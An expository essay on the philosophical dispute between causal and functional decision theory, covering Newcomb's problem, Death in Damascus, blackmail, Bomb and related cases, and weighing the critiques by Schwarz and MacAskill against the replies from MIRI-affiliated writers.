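# Philosophers' Defenses of Causal Decision Theory Against Functional Decision Theory

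## What is the case against two-boxing, and who answered it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Its two main schools have disagreed for decades over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that both are wrong. They proposed functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs and wherever somebody accurately predicts it. Both worked at the Machine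 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit outside academic philosophy. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill replied publicly, Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) and MacAskill in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has since left. The agent can take B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

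Two-boxers reason that box B is already full or empty, that nothing the agent does now can change that, and that box A adds $1,000 either way. One-boxers point out that people who take only box B nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

### How each theory reaches its answer

Under all three theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem with three characters: Eve, who follows EDT; Carl, who follows CDT; and Fiona, who follows FDT.

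Eve asks how likely a full box is *given* each act. If she one-boxes, B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. If she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000. She one-boxes. (The paper prints $999,000 for the first figure, but its own probabilities give $990,000, and nothing hangs on the slip.)

Carl holds the contents of box B fixed, because his act cannot affect them. If *p* is the probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so Carl doesn't need to know *p*.

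Fiona gets Eve's numbers, $990,000 against $11,000, but by a route much closer to Carl's. Here are the rules that Carl and Fiona follow:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

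*P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* what she has observed and *V* the value of the outcome; "argmax" picks the *a* that makes the expectation largest. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable directly, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Eve's rule has no *do* in it, because she conditions on the act as she would on any other news. Carl sets the variable for his physical act, and the prediction isn't downstream of that. Fiona sets the variable for the output of her decision function, and in her graph both her act and the prediction are downstream. The underlines mark the name of a variable in her model, so she needn't already know what she will decide.

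Carl and Fiona also treat the observation *x* differently. Carl uses it to update his probabilities, while Fiona uses it to determine which output she sets. That is why she leaves the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a prediction made yesterday can depend on a decision made today. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other, though neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two systems that compute the same function would both behave differently if that function had a different output. A shared colour doesn't create this dependence, because if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. On their account, a good predictor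 has something like a second calculator in her head, running the agent's own decision function.

The difficulty with this idea is that a function's output is logically necessary. To imagine a different output, Fiona must suppose that something logically or mathematically impossible is true, which is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do this.

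### The smoking lesion

Fiona and Eve, who so far might differ only in how they explain their choices, choose differently in the smoking lesion case. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

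Eve's calculation has the same form as in Newcomb's problem. Smoking would be evidence that something is wrong with her arteries, so she abstains and gives up $1,000 without improving her chances. Carl smokes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and refraining. Fiona one-boxes and smokes, because the predictor models her decision function and so the prediction varies with its output, while the cancer does not depend on that function and stays fixed in her graph.

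Yudkowsky and Soares support this split with a thought experiment about contracts. Carl would eagerly accept a contract binding him to one-box if it were offered before the prediction, but he would refuse one binding him not to smoke if it were offered before the cancer spreads. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems differ in some way that matters to choice.

They do, but a two-boxer can explain how without FDT, because signing early *causes* the predictor to fill the box. Schwarz, in a blog post about teaching the puzzle to undergraduates, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The dispute is over what to do after the prediction, and the contracts don't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely heavily on the lesion problem either. They describe it as badly confused, since it requires an agent who doesn't know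 her own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

### Death in Damascus

The paper's first objection is that CDT's followers end up poorer. The second is about what Carl has to imagine to reach his answer.

Carl faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had he taken only box B, he will say that he would have left with nothing, and that he is glad he took both. But in the scenario he describes, a perfect predictor makes a mistake about this very choice. Yudkowsky and Soares add a stronger version of the objection, arguing that holding the prediction fixed while the act changes means changing what the agent's body does while keeping the output of her decision function the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

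They illustrate the charge with an old story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death meets an agent in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicts people perfectly, and his appointment book already lists the city where he will look for her. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. If she and Death are in different cities, she survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Fiona accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. Carl keeps changing his mind. When he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, and with Death's location held fixed, Aleppo looks safer. Once he expects to flee, Damascus looks safer. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, has a procedure in which Carl revises his beliefs until neither city looks better, which happens when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay.

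Then somebody offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so choosing a city by flipping it gives Carl a 50% chance of survival. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) sets the value of survival at $1,000 and treats travel as free. Let *q* be Carl's probability that Death is in Damascus. Fleeing is worth $1,000*q* and staying is worth $1,000(1 − *q*). These add up to $1,000, so the better of the two is always worth at least $500. The coin is worth $499 after subtracting its price, so Carl turns it down, even though he fully believes that he will die without it. This is the most uncomfortable result in the paper for a causal theorist, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for one-boxing.

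### How the exchange arose

Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. By his account, he recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception partly to explain why the theory was having a hard time in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

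MacAskill wrote his note a year later, after Carl Shulman, a researcher who knew both camps, suggested a quick way to get at the disagreement between academics and the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky. MacAskill apologised in advance that the note was sloppier than a philosophy paper. Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of MIRI's kind, commented on the draft and then at length under the published version. A MIRI employee who writes as Vaniver, and who had edited the paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, did the same. That paper was already circulating in 2017, when Soares answered a reader's questions about it in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. It passed peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

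Schwarz thinks that two-boxing is clearly right, whereas MacAskill mainly aims to show that FDT fails. The alternative MacAskill offers is a broadened causal theory that assesses characters and rules as well as acts. He also has reservations about two-boxing. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is true. If EDT is true, her choice is also evidence about what many similar agents elsewhere will do, so far more is at stake than if CDT is true. They conclude that she should typically act on EDT even if she finds CDT considerably more likely, and they extend the argument to people who are unsure between CDT and FDT.

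### Schwarz's answer

Of the two critics, Schwarz is the one who disputes the charge that causal theorists imagine impossible things. He argues that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, she imagines your decision function outputting one-boxing and you acting on that decision. She doesn't imagine your function outputting two-boxing while your hand does something else. He adds that CDT has many detailed formulations and that the paper leaves out nearly all of them in favour of Pearl's, which he finds comparatively sketchy. He argues that even Pearl's version plausibly needs no impossible suppositions, and that those of David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't.

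This reply seems right against the calculator version of the charge. The charge was an odd one for Yudkowsky and Soares to make, since their own theory relies on counterpossibles. A functional theorist could reply that if your function outputs one-boxing, then so does the predictor's copy of it. But the causal theorist can imagine an agent who decides differently from the way you in fact decide, and a predictor who modelled you and therefore got it wrong. That is unlikely with a 99% accurate predictor, but possible.

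The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares neglect other formulations of CDT is weaker. They note that they rely on only one feature of Pearl's graphs, the causal independence of act and prediction, and every version of CDT that two-boxes shares that feature.

The milder version of the charge still holds, because Carl does imagine the predictor failing. This is awkward when the predictor is perfect and the world is deterministic, as in the paper's version of Death in Damascus. If the laws of nature and the distant past together fix what Carl does, then for him to have done otherwise, either a law or the past would have to be different. A broken law of nature would not be a contradiction. But Schwarz has written that giving up either the laws or the past is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT, and that his one worry about the theory is how exactly to formulate it.

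As for the coin, Schwarz replies that most causal theorists deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases. The original is Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), and Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, devotes a whole dissertation to defending CDT against it. Schwarz's own reply is a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He starts from the instability. A causal agent cannot settle on either city, so she ends in a state of indecision, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Everything then depends on what Death can foresee. With survival worth 10, death worth 0 and the coin costing a small fee *d*, the average scores look like this at first:

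| What Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two rows, which is a fair point against the view that the story simply favours EDT. But Ahmed's case and the one in the FDT paper both belong to the third row, where doing better in the other two doesn't help. Schwarz argues that CDT does not really recommend indecision in that row. An agent who knows that Death can foresee the tie-break knows that she will die if she stays undecided, so every definite option looks better to her. Yet once she is sure she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better still, because it saves the fee. No choice or state of indecision is stable.

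Schwarz calls this "a little awkward". He suggests that decision theory may give no verdict here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states, and that tossing the coin is the best of those states by the most natural measure. So on his version Carl doesn't refuse the coin, and not every causal theorist has to accept the paper's result. But Schwarz gives up a definite verdict from CDT itself. *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects this solution on the ground that a general theory of rational action has to give one.

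Levinstein and Soares also have a case in which appealing to instability does not help defenders of CDT. Death will again be wherever he predicts the agent will go, but she now has a third option, an expensive climb up Mount Olympus. Dying there includes a conversation with the gods and is worth $500 on balance, while surviving there is worth −$1. Dying in Aleppo or Damascus is worth nothing, and surviving in either is worth $1,000. Wherever Death is, going to either city is worth more than climbing the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. The causal agent dies in a city with nothing, and Fiona dies on Olympus with $500. But as in Newcomb's problem, the act that is worse in every state goes with the better result, so anyone who takes both boxes because one-boxing is worse in every state can reject the climb for the same reason.

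## Should you act on what you can already see?

In Newcomb's problem the agent can't see into box B, and in Death in Damascus she can't read Death's appointment book, so she has to work with probabilities. Schwarz and MacAskill both raise cases against FDT in which the agent can see which option is worse and FDT still recommends it.

### Transparent boxes

The mildest case is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. The agent sees that both are full, so she can get $1,001,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking only B. Carl and Eve take both boxes, while Fiona takes only B.

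Fiona's calculation includes outcomes that she can see haven't happened. If her decision function outputs one-boxing when she sees that B is full, she expects the same $990,000 as with an opaque box, plus $10 for the 1% chance that she finds B empty and takes the $1,000 from A. If it outputs two-boxing, she expects $11,000, as before. So she takes only B and leaves the $1,000 in A.

One argument for her choice is that rational agents should never expect new information to make them worse off. Eve one-boxes when B is opaque and two-boxes when she can see into it, so she would pay for a blindfold. This counts against EDT but not against Carl, who takes both boxes either way.

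Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and staying in the desert would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so neither Carl nor Eve would pay. Both know this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. Fiona would pay, so she can promise honestly and nearly always gets a lift.

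The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes: a predictor does the agent a favour worth $1 million if and only if she predicts that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing don't deserve much trust.

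But the difference in framing may matter, because the hitchhiker gave her word to somebody who saved her life. A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested a case without a promise, which Schwarz then tidied up. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9 if she asked, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, because he ends up with $11 if he returns it and $10 if he doesn't. But Fred has promised nothing, and it is hard to see why keeping the $20 would be irrational. The intuition that the hitchhiker should pay therefore seems to reflect respect for a promise more than support for FDT.

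### Blackmail

In the FDT paper's "mechanical blackmail" case, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The agent receives the blackmail letter. Carl and Eve pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000.

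Fiona's answer depends on how often the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. Suppose it is 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, which averages $900. So Fiona refuses, with the letter in her hand and in the knowledge that the blackmailer got her wrong. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and she pays. (The paper prints "0.011%" here, which must be a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110.) In general, if the demand is *c*, the damage is *D* and the error rate is ε, FDT refuses when

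$$\varepsilon D < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{c}{D}.$$

In Schwarz's version, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people react, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT may end up in this position. You are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't deter anybody. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT's reason for refusing is that people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but he doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who has just received one, since avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

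He attached no figures to the example. If ruin costs $1,000,000, then by the formula an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer errs less than once in a million. In October 2022 a commenter called James wrote on Schwarz's blog that Schwarz had made a major mistake, because an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and can calculate how small that is. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but replied that there is still a possible case in which the blackmailer is highly reliable and an FDT agent refuses to pay $1. He asked whether James disagreed with that, and if not, where the mistake was.

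Schwarz is right about the logic, since one possible case is enough for a counterexample. James's point still limits what the example shows. Real blackmailers surely misjudge people far more often than once in a million, so under FDT practically any real victim should pay the $1.

The threshold is odd from the victim's point of view, though. Suppose two people have each received the letter, one from a blackmailer who errs once in 500,000 cases and the other from one who errs once in two million. Each will lose $1 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. FDT tells the first to pay, because refusing costs $2 on average, and the second to refuse, because it costs 50 cents. In his referee's report, Schwarz traced the oddity to the fact that FDT favours refusing because of scenarios in which there is no blackmail and so nothing to refuse.

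### Bomb

MacAskill's example, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is the harshest of the three. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

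Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function output Left, the simulation would have done so too, the box would almost certainly be empty, and you would keep your $100.

The arithmetic is the same as for blackmail. An agent who would take Right in this position loses $100, while one who would take Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case she burns to death. If death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, being disposed to take Left costs *D*/10²⁴ on average, which is less than $100 if *D* is below $10²⁶. That is about a trillion years of world economic output, so an agent who follows FDT and puts a remotely ordinary price on her life will take the bomb.

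MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a chooser who is certain what each act will bring must take the act with the highest payoff. He regards this as a constraint on any plausible theory, since expected utility is needed only when outcomes are uncertain. One might object that nobody should ever be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that people are certain of whatever they count as their evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

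One commenter objected that people reason badly about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. At a 1% error rate, for example, someone who would take Left loses $10 on average and someone who would take Right loses $100. But the agent can still see a $1,000 fine in Left and a $100 fee on Right, and under FDT she should still take the fine, so the violation doesn't depend on the outcome being horrible.

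Eve agrees with Carl in all three cases. Once she has seen what is in the boxes, or is holding the letter, her act is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain or whether the letter was sent. So the cases count against FDT but give no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

### Judging a choice by the odds beforehand

Demski replies that MacAskill judges the choice from the wrong point. He appeals to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation, and the prior is the probabilities that describe a problem before the agent has observed anything in it. By that standard, taking Left is plainly the better policy. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one in your favour and then calling the bet irrational.

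MacAskill had seen the appeal to the prior in a comment on his draft, and he answered it with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose you used to think that you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judged by the prior, he says, you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like. That is correct, and writing out the value of a policy π shows why:

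$$U(\pi)=\sum_{x} P_\pi(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big(V \mid x,\ \pi(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is what the agent might observe, π(*x*) is what the policy tells her to do if she observes it, and *P*π(*x*) is the prior probability that someone with that policy observes *x*. When the probabilities of the observations don't depend on the policy, the best policy is just the best act for each observation, and evaluating policies by the prior gives the same advice as updating on what you observe. For example, tasting a sandwich is equally likely to show that you like hummus whatever you would then order. In Bomb the probabilities do depend on the policy, since someone who would take Left sees the bomb once in a trillion trillion cases and someone who would take Right sees it almost every time.

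So the sandwich objection fails, but the comparison with the gambler is also flawed, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who has seen the dice land and can still get out of the bet for $100. Vaniver compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. This comparison has the same flaw, because the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded.

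A defender of FDT can object that both comparisons ignore how the odds in Bomb depend on what the agent would do after seeing the result. Vaniver has a better example that includes this dependence. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, her two dollars against your one. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, she pays only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. Suppose you lose. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar, since paying now gets you nothing. But an agent who would pay gains an average of 50 cents per bet, while one who would back out gains nothing.

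This shows a real drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who obeys it can't profit from a bet that is clearly in her favour unless she can bind herself in advance. A causal theorist will reply, as she does about the contract in Newcomb's problem, that she would gladly bind herself before the toss, but that handing over a dollar afterwards is still a waste. Vaniver admits that the step from considering only what an act causes to considering everything needs a justification, and would like a more compelling case for it than has been made.

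Other commenters, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, use Parfit's hitchhiker in the same way. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it. MacAskill accepts this, holding that it is good to be the sort of person who pays, although the act itself is wrong. In a comment on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, which argues for taking Left, one critic said that he would pay the driver but would not take the bomb. He explained that the driver has given him his life for a far smaller price, whereas taking Left gives up his life for nothing. If the hitchhiker cares about repaying that debt, paying isn't the worse act by her own values, so she doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

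### Making the bad case impossible

Soares gives a more ambitious defence in a 2017 MIRI dialogue. If an agent is a deterministic program, only one of the acts she considers is consistent with how the program works. The point of writing a program that picks the best act is to make it contradictory for her to do anything worse. Soares extends this argument from acts to situations. To decide whether to send a threat, a perfect predictor has to imagine the agent holding the threatening letter. If she would refuse to pay, the imagined scene conflicts with the predictor's policy of threatening only those who would pay. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that the agent never actually refuses a threat, because the predictor foresees that she would and doesn't send one.

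*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar claim about Bomb, that people who take Left virtually never find a bomb there. The critic in the comments kept replying that, by stipulation, you have found one. Another participant suggested that the two sides were reading different problems. An ordinary reader assumes the scene is real, while a defender of FDT thinks that depends on the agent's policy.

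That diagnosis seems right, but it helps the defenders only when the predictor is perfect. Nobody then ever takes Left and burns, so the objector is describing something that can't happen. MacAskill and Schwarz both stipulate a predictor who can err. However rarely she errs, the scene is possible, the person in it really does burn, and taking Left involves no contradiction. The argument is then reduced to Demski's point that the policy makes the bad outcome very unlikely. When someone on Schwarz's blog passed on the suggestion that a victim who refuses to pay is probably a hypothetical version of herself, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real one, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

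### What the simulation sees

A commenter who works with UDT thinks that one version of Bomb does succeed against it. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated chooser sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left, as you would if Left were empty. If you nevertheless find a bomb there, the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and UDT recommends Right, as everyone else does.

Now suppose the simulation sees a bomb, as you do. Then you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Somebody who cares only about herself, the one doing the thinking, can reason, "If I am the simulation, I will end as soon as I choose, so my choice makes no difference to me. If I am real, taking Left will kill me. So I should take Right." UDT can't recommend this, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", and so in effect makes her care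 about her copies as much as about herself. The commenter thinks this is a problem for a theory meant for human beings, but not for designing an AI, which needn't be selfish in this way.

Another participant objected that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but replied that she hadn't committed herself, and couldn't see how to fault her for taking Right unless her selfishness was itself a mistake. The objector then accepted that Right would be rational for her. This is a considerable concession because most people who recoil from Bomb are presumably worried about their own survival. The selfish argument for Right does depend on the predictor's method. If the predictor can predict people without creating anyone who might wonder whether they are real, the agent knows that she isn't a simulation, and the argument is even simpler.

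### Whether the past matters

Demski observes that if you delete the predictor from Bomb and leave only a deadly box and a $100 box, the problem is the same according to CDT and EDT but completely different according to FDT. Schwarz agrees with CDT and EDT on this. He says that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right in it. He knows that FDT denies this but has found no convincing argument for the denial.

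The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, which also discusses Bomb, defends FDT's advice in such cases as a way of cooperating with your past self, and presents this as a reason from outside decision theory. This makes the advice easier to understand, but it gives up the claim that a causal theorist has miscalculated. She can agree that loyalty to her past self would favour Left but deny that she owes her past self her life.

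Soares's correspondent in the 2017 dialogue, whom MIRI left anonymous, made an objection close to Schwarz's. The correspondent argued that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but that someone who cares about how her own life goes from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares answered that such a person should at least commit now to acting like Fiona in every problem that begins in the future, and that all causal theorists ought to agree with this.

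For the remaining problems, which have already begun, he offers another blackmail case. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and can release a virus that would do $150 million of damage to each of them. Only a payment of $100 million can stop the virus, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. But the researcher's prediction is based on the original code, and rewriting the system now can't cause that prediction to change. A system that follows causal decision theory therefore sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, and it pays.

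Soares thinks this should put people off CDT, but he doesn't claim it refutes the theory. He says that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument would make a true causal agent want to use anything else in problems that began in her past. Schwarz would call it insane to refuse to pay the $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

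## Do agents who follow FDT do better?

If neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, comparing how well agents do under each theory might settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on this comparison. They admit that no theory does best in every problem, because somebody could always pay people for following a rival. But they claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

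### What makes a problem fair

Two-boxers have a standard answer to the charge that they end up poorer: Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can do that. They imagine a predictor who rewards only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The reward would be no reason to think the theory correct. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor is different, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however she reaches that decision.

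Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a game that shows why they have no exact definition of fairness. Somebody has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The result depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to fit the informal definition. Yet Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to Fiona, and that one should compare her result with Carl's against a copy of Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general.

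Schwarz objects that whether FDT agents do better in fair problems varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. To count the problem as fair, one must already accept that the prediction depends on the choice in FDT's sense. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading of "depends" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

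I think he is mostly right. In Newcomb's problem, unlike the alphabet case, people who would choose alike can expect the same payoff, whatever theory they follow. This is a neutral way to separate the two cases, and a causal theorist can accept it. But people who would choose alike can also expect the same payoff in the game with Fiona's copy, and she loses that game.

Schwarz also asks which people we should compare. In the transparent boxes problem, Carl leaves with $1,000 more than Fiona if they both see a full box, and each leaves with $1,000 if they both see an empty one. But Fiona does far better on average, because she sees far more full boxes. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare the theories' results over a wide range of problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and CDT generally does better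 on that test. He admits he can't prove that his test is the better one.

### Procreation

In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, even the population average doesn't obviously favour FDT. Suppose I am deciding whether to have children, and I know having them would make my life miserable. I also have reason to believe my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I might well not exist, and I would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells me to have children, although I do exist and would be happier without them.

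Some arithmetic shows what the case requires. Let a good life be worth *g*, a miserable one *m* and no life at all 0, and let *q* be the probability that my father would have remained childless if FDT had recommended it. Having children is then worth *m* by FDT's reckoning, and remaining childless is worth (1 − *q*)*g*. FDT recommends children when

$$m > (1-q)\,g .$$

If a good life is worth 10 and a miserable one 4, *q* has to be above 60%.

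James, the commenter who had challenged the blackmail example, called the situation impossible. He argued that the agent's father didn't depend on his own choice for his existence in the way the agent does, so the father had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he had written only that the agent has *reason to believe* the father faced the same choice.

A defender of FDT who isn't at MIRI made a more interesting reply on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. He argued that Procreation gives the two agents different problems, because only the FDT agent has a father who shares her theory. In a fair version, he said, father and child would both follow whichever theory is being tested. The FDT child would then be miserable, but the CDT child would never have been born.

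Suppose for simplicity that the father certainly faced the same choice and that, if he followed FDT, he had a child. The possible results are:

| | Child follows FDT | Child follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | Miserable life | Good life |
| Father followed CDT | No life | No life |

Schwarz compares the two children in the top row, and the CDT child does better. FDT's defender compares the top left cell with the bottom right, and the FDT child does better. This repeats the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because a causal theorist holds the father's theory fixed, since the child can't affect it, while a functional theorist lets it vary with the child's. A test that requires father and child to share a theory therefore assumes FDT's answer.

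### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz distinguishes one-boxing from deciding to one-box. He uses "binding" to mean turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. He has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent could do this. If she had bound herself before the prediction, she would later take one box without deciding to. Schwarz holds that a rational agent may end up one-boxing, but that nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box.

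The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks we should all bind ourselves now, in case we ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but a demon has tried to detect what you would do in the *original* problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if you would two-box there, and leaves the box empty if you would one-box. Everyone, including a follower of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People who would two-box in the original problem then get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box get $1,000.

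Suppose the predictor and the demon never err, and you will face each of them once. A one-boxer will get $1,000,000 from the predictor and $1,000 from the demon, for a total of $1,001,000, while a two-boxer will get $1,000 from the predictor and $1,001,000 from the demon, for a total of $1,002,000. So a one-boxer earns more on average only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than its opposite, and Schwarz sees no reason to think it is.

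Yudkowsky and Soares had addressed this kind of case five years earlier. Their paper mentions a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and they call this unfair because it punishes agents for what they would do in a *different* problem. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge are completely analogous, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards the choice you are now making, while no choice you could make in front of the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge would have earned you the million.

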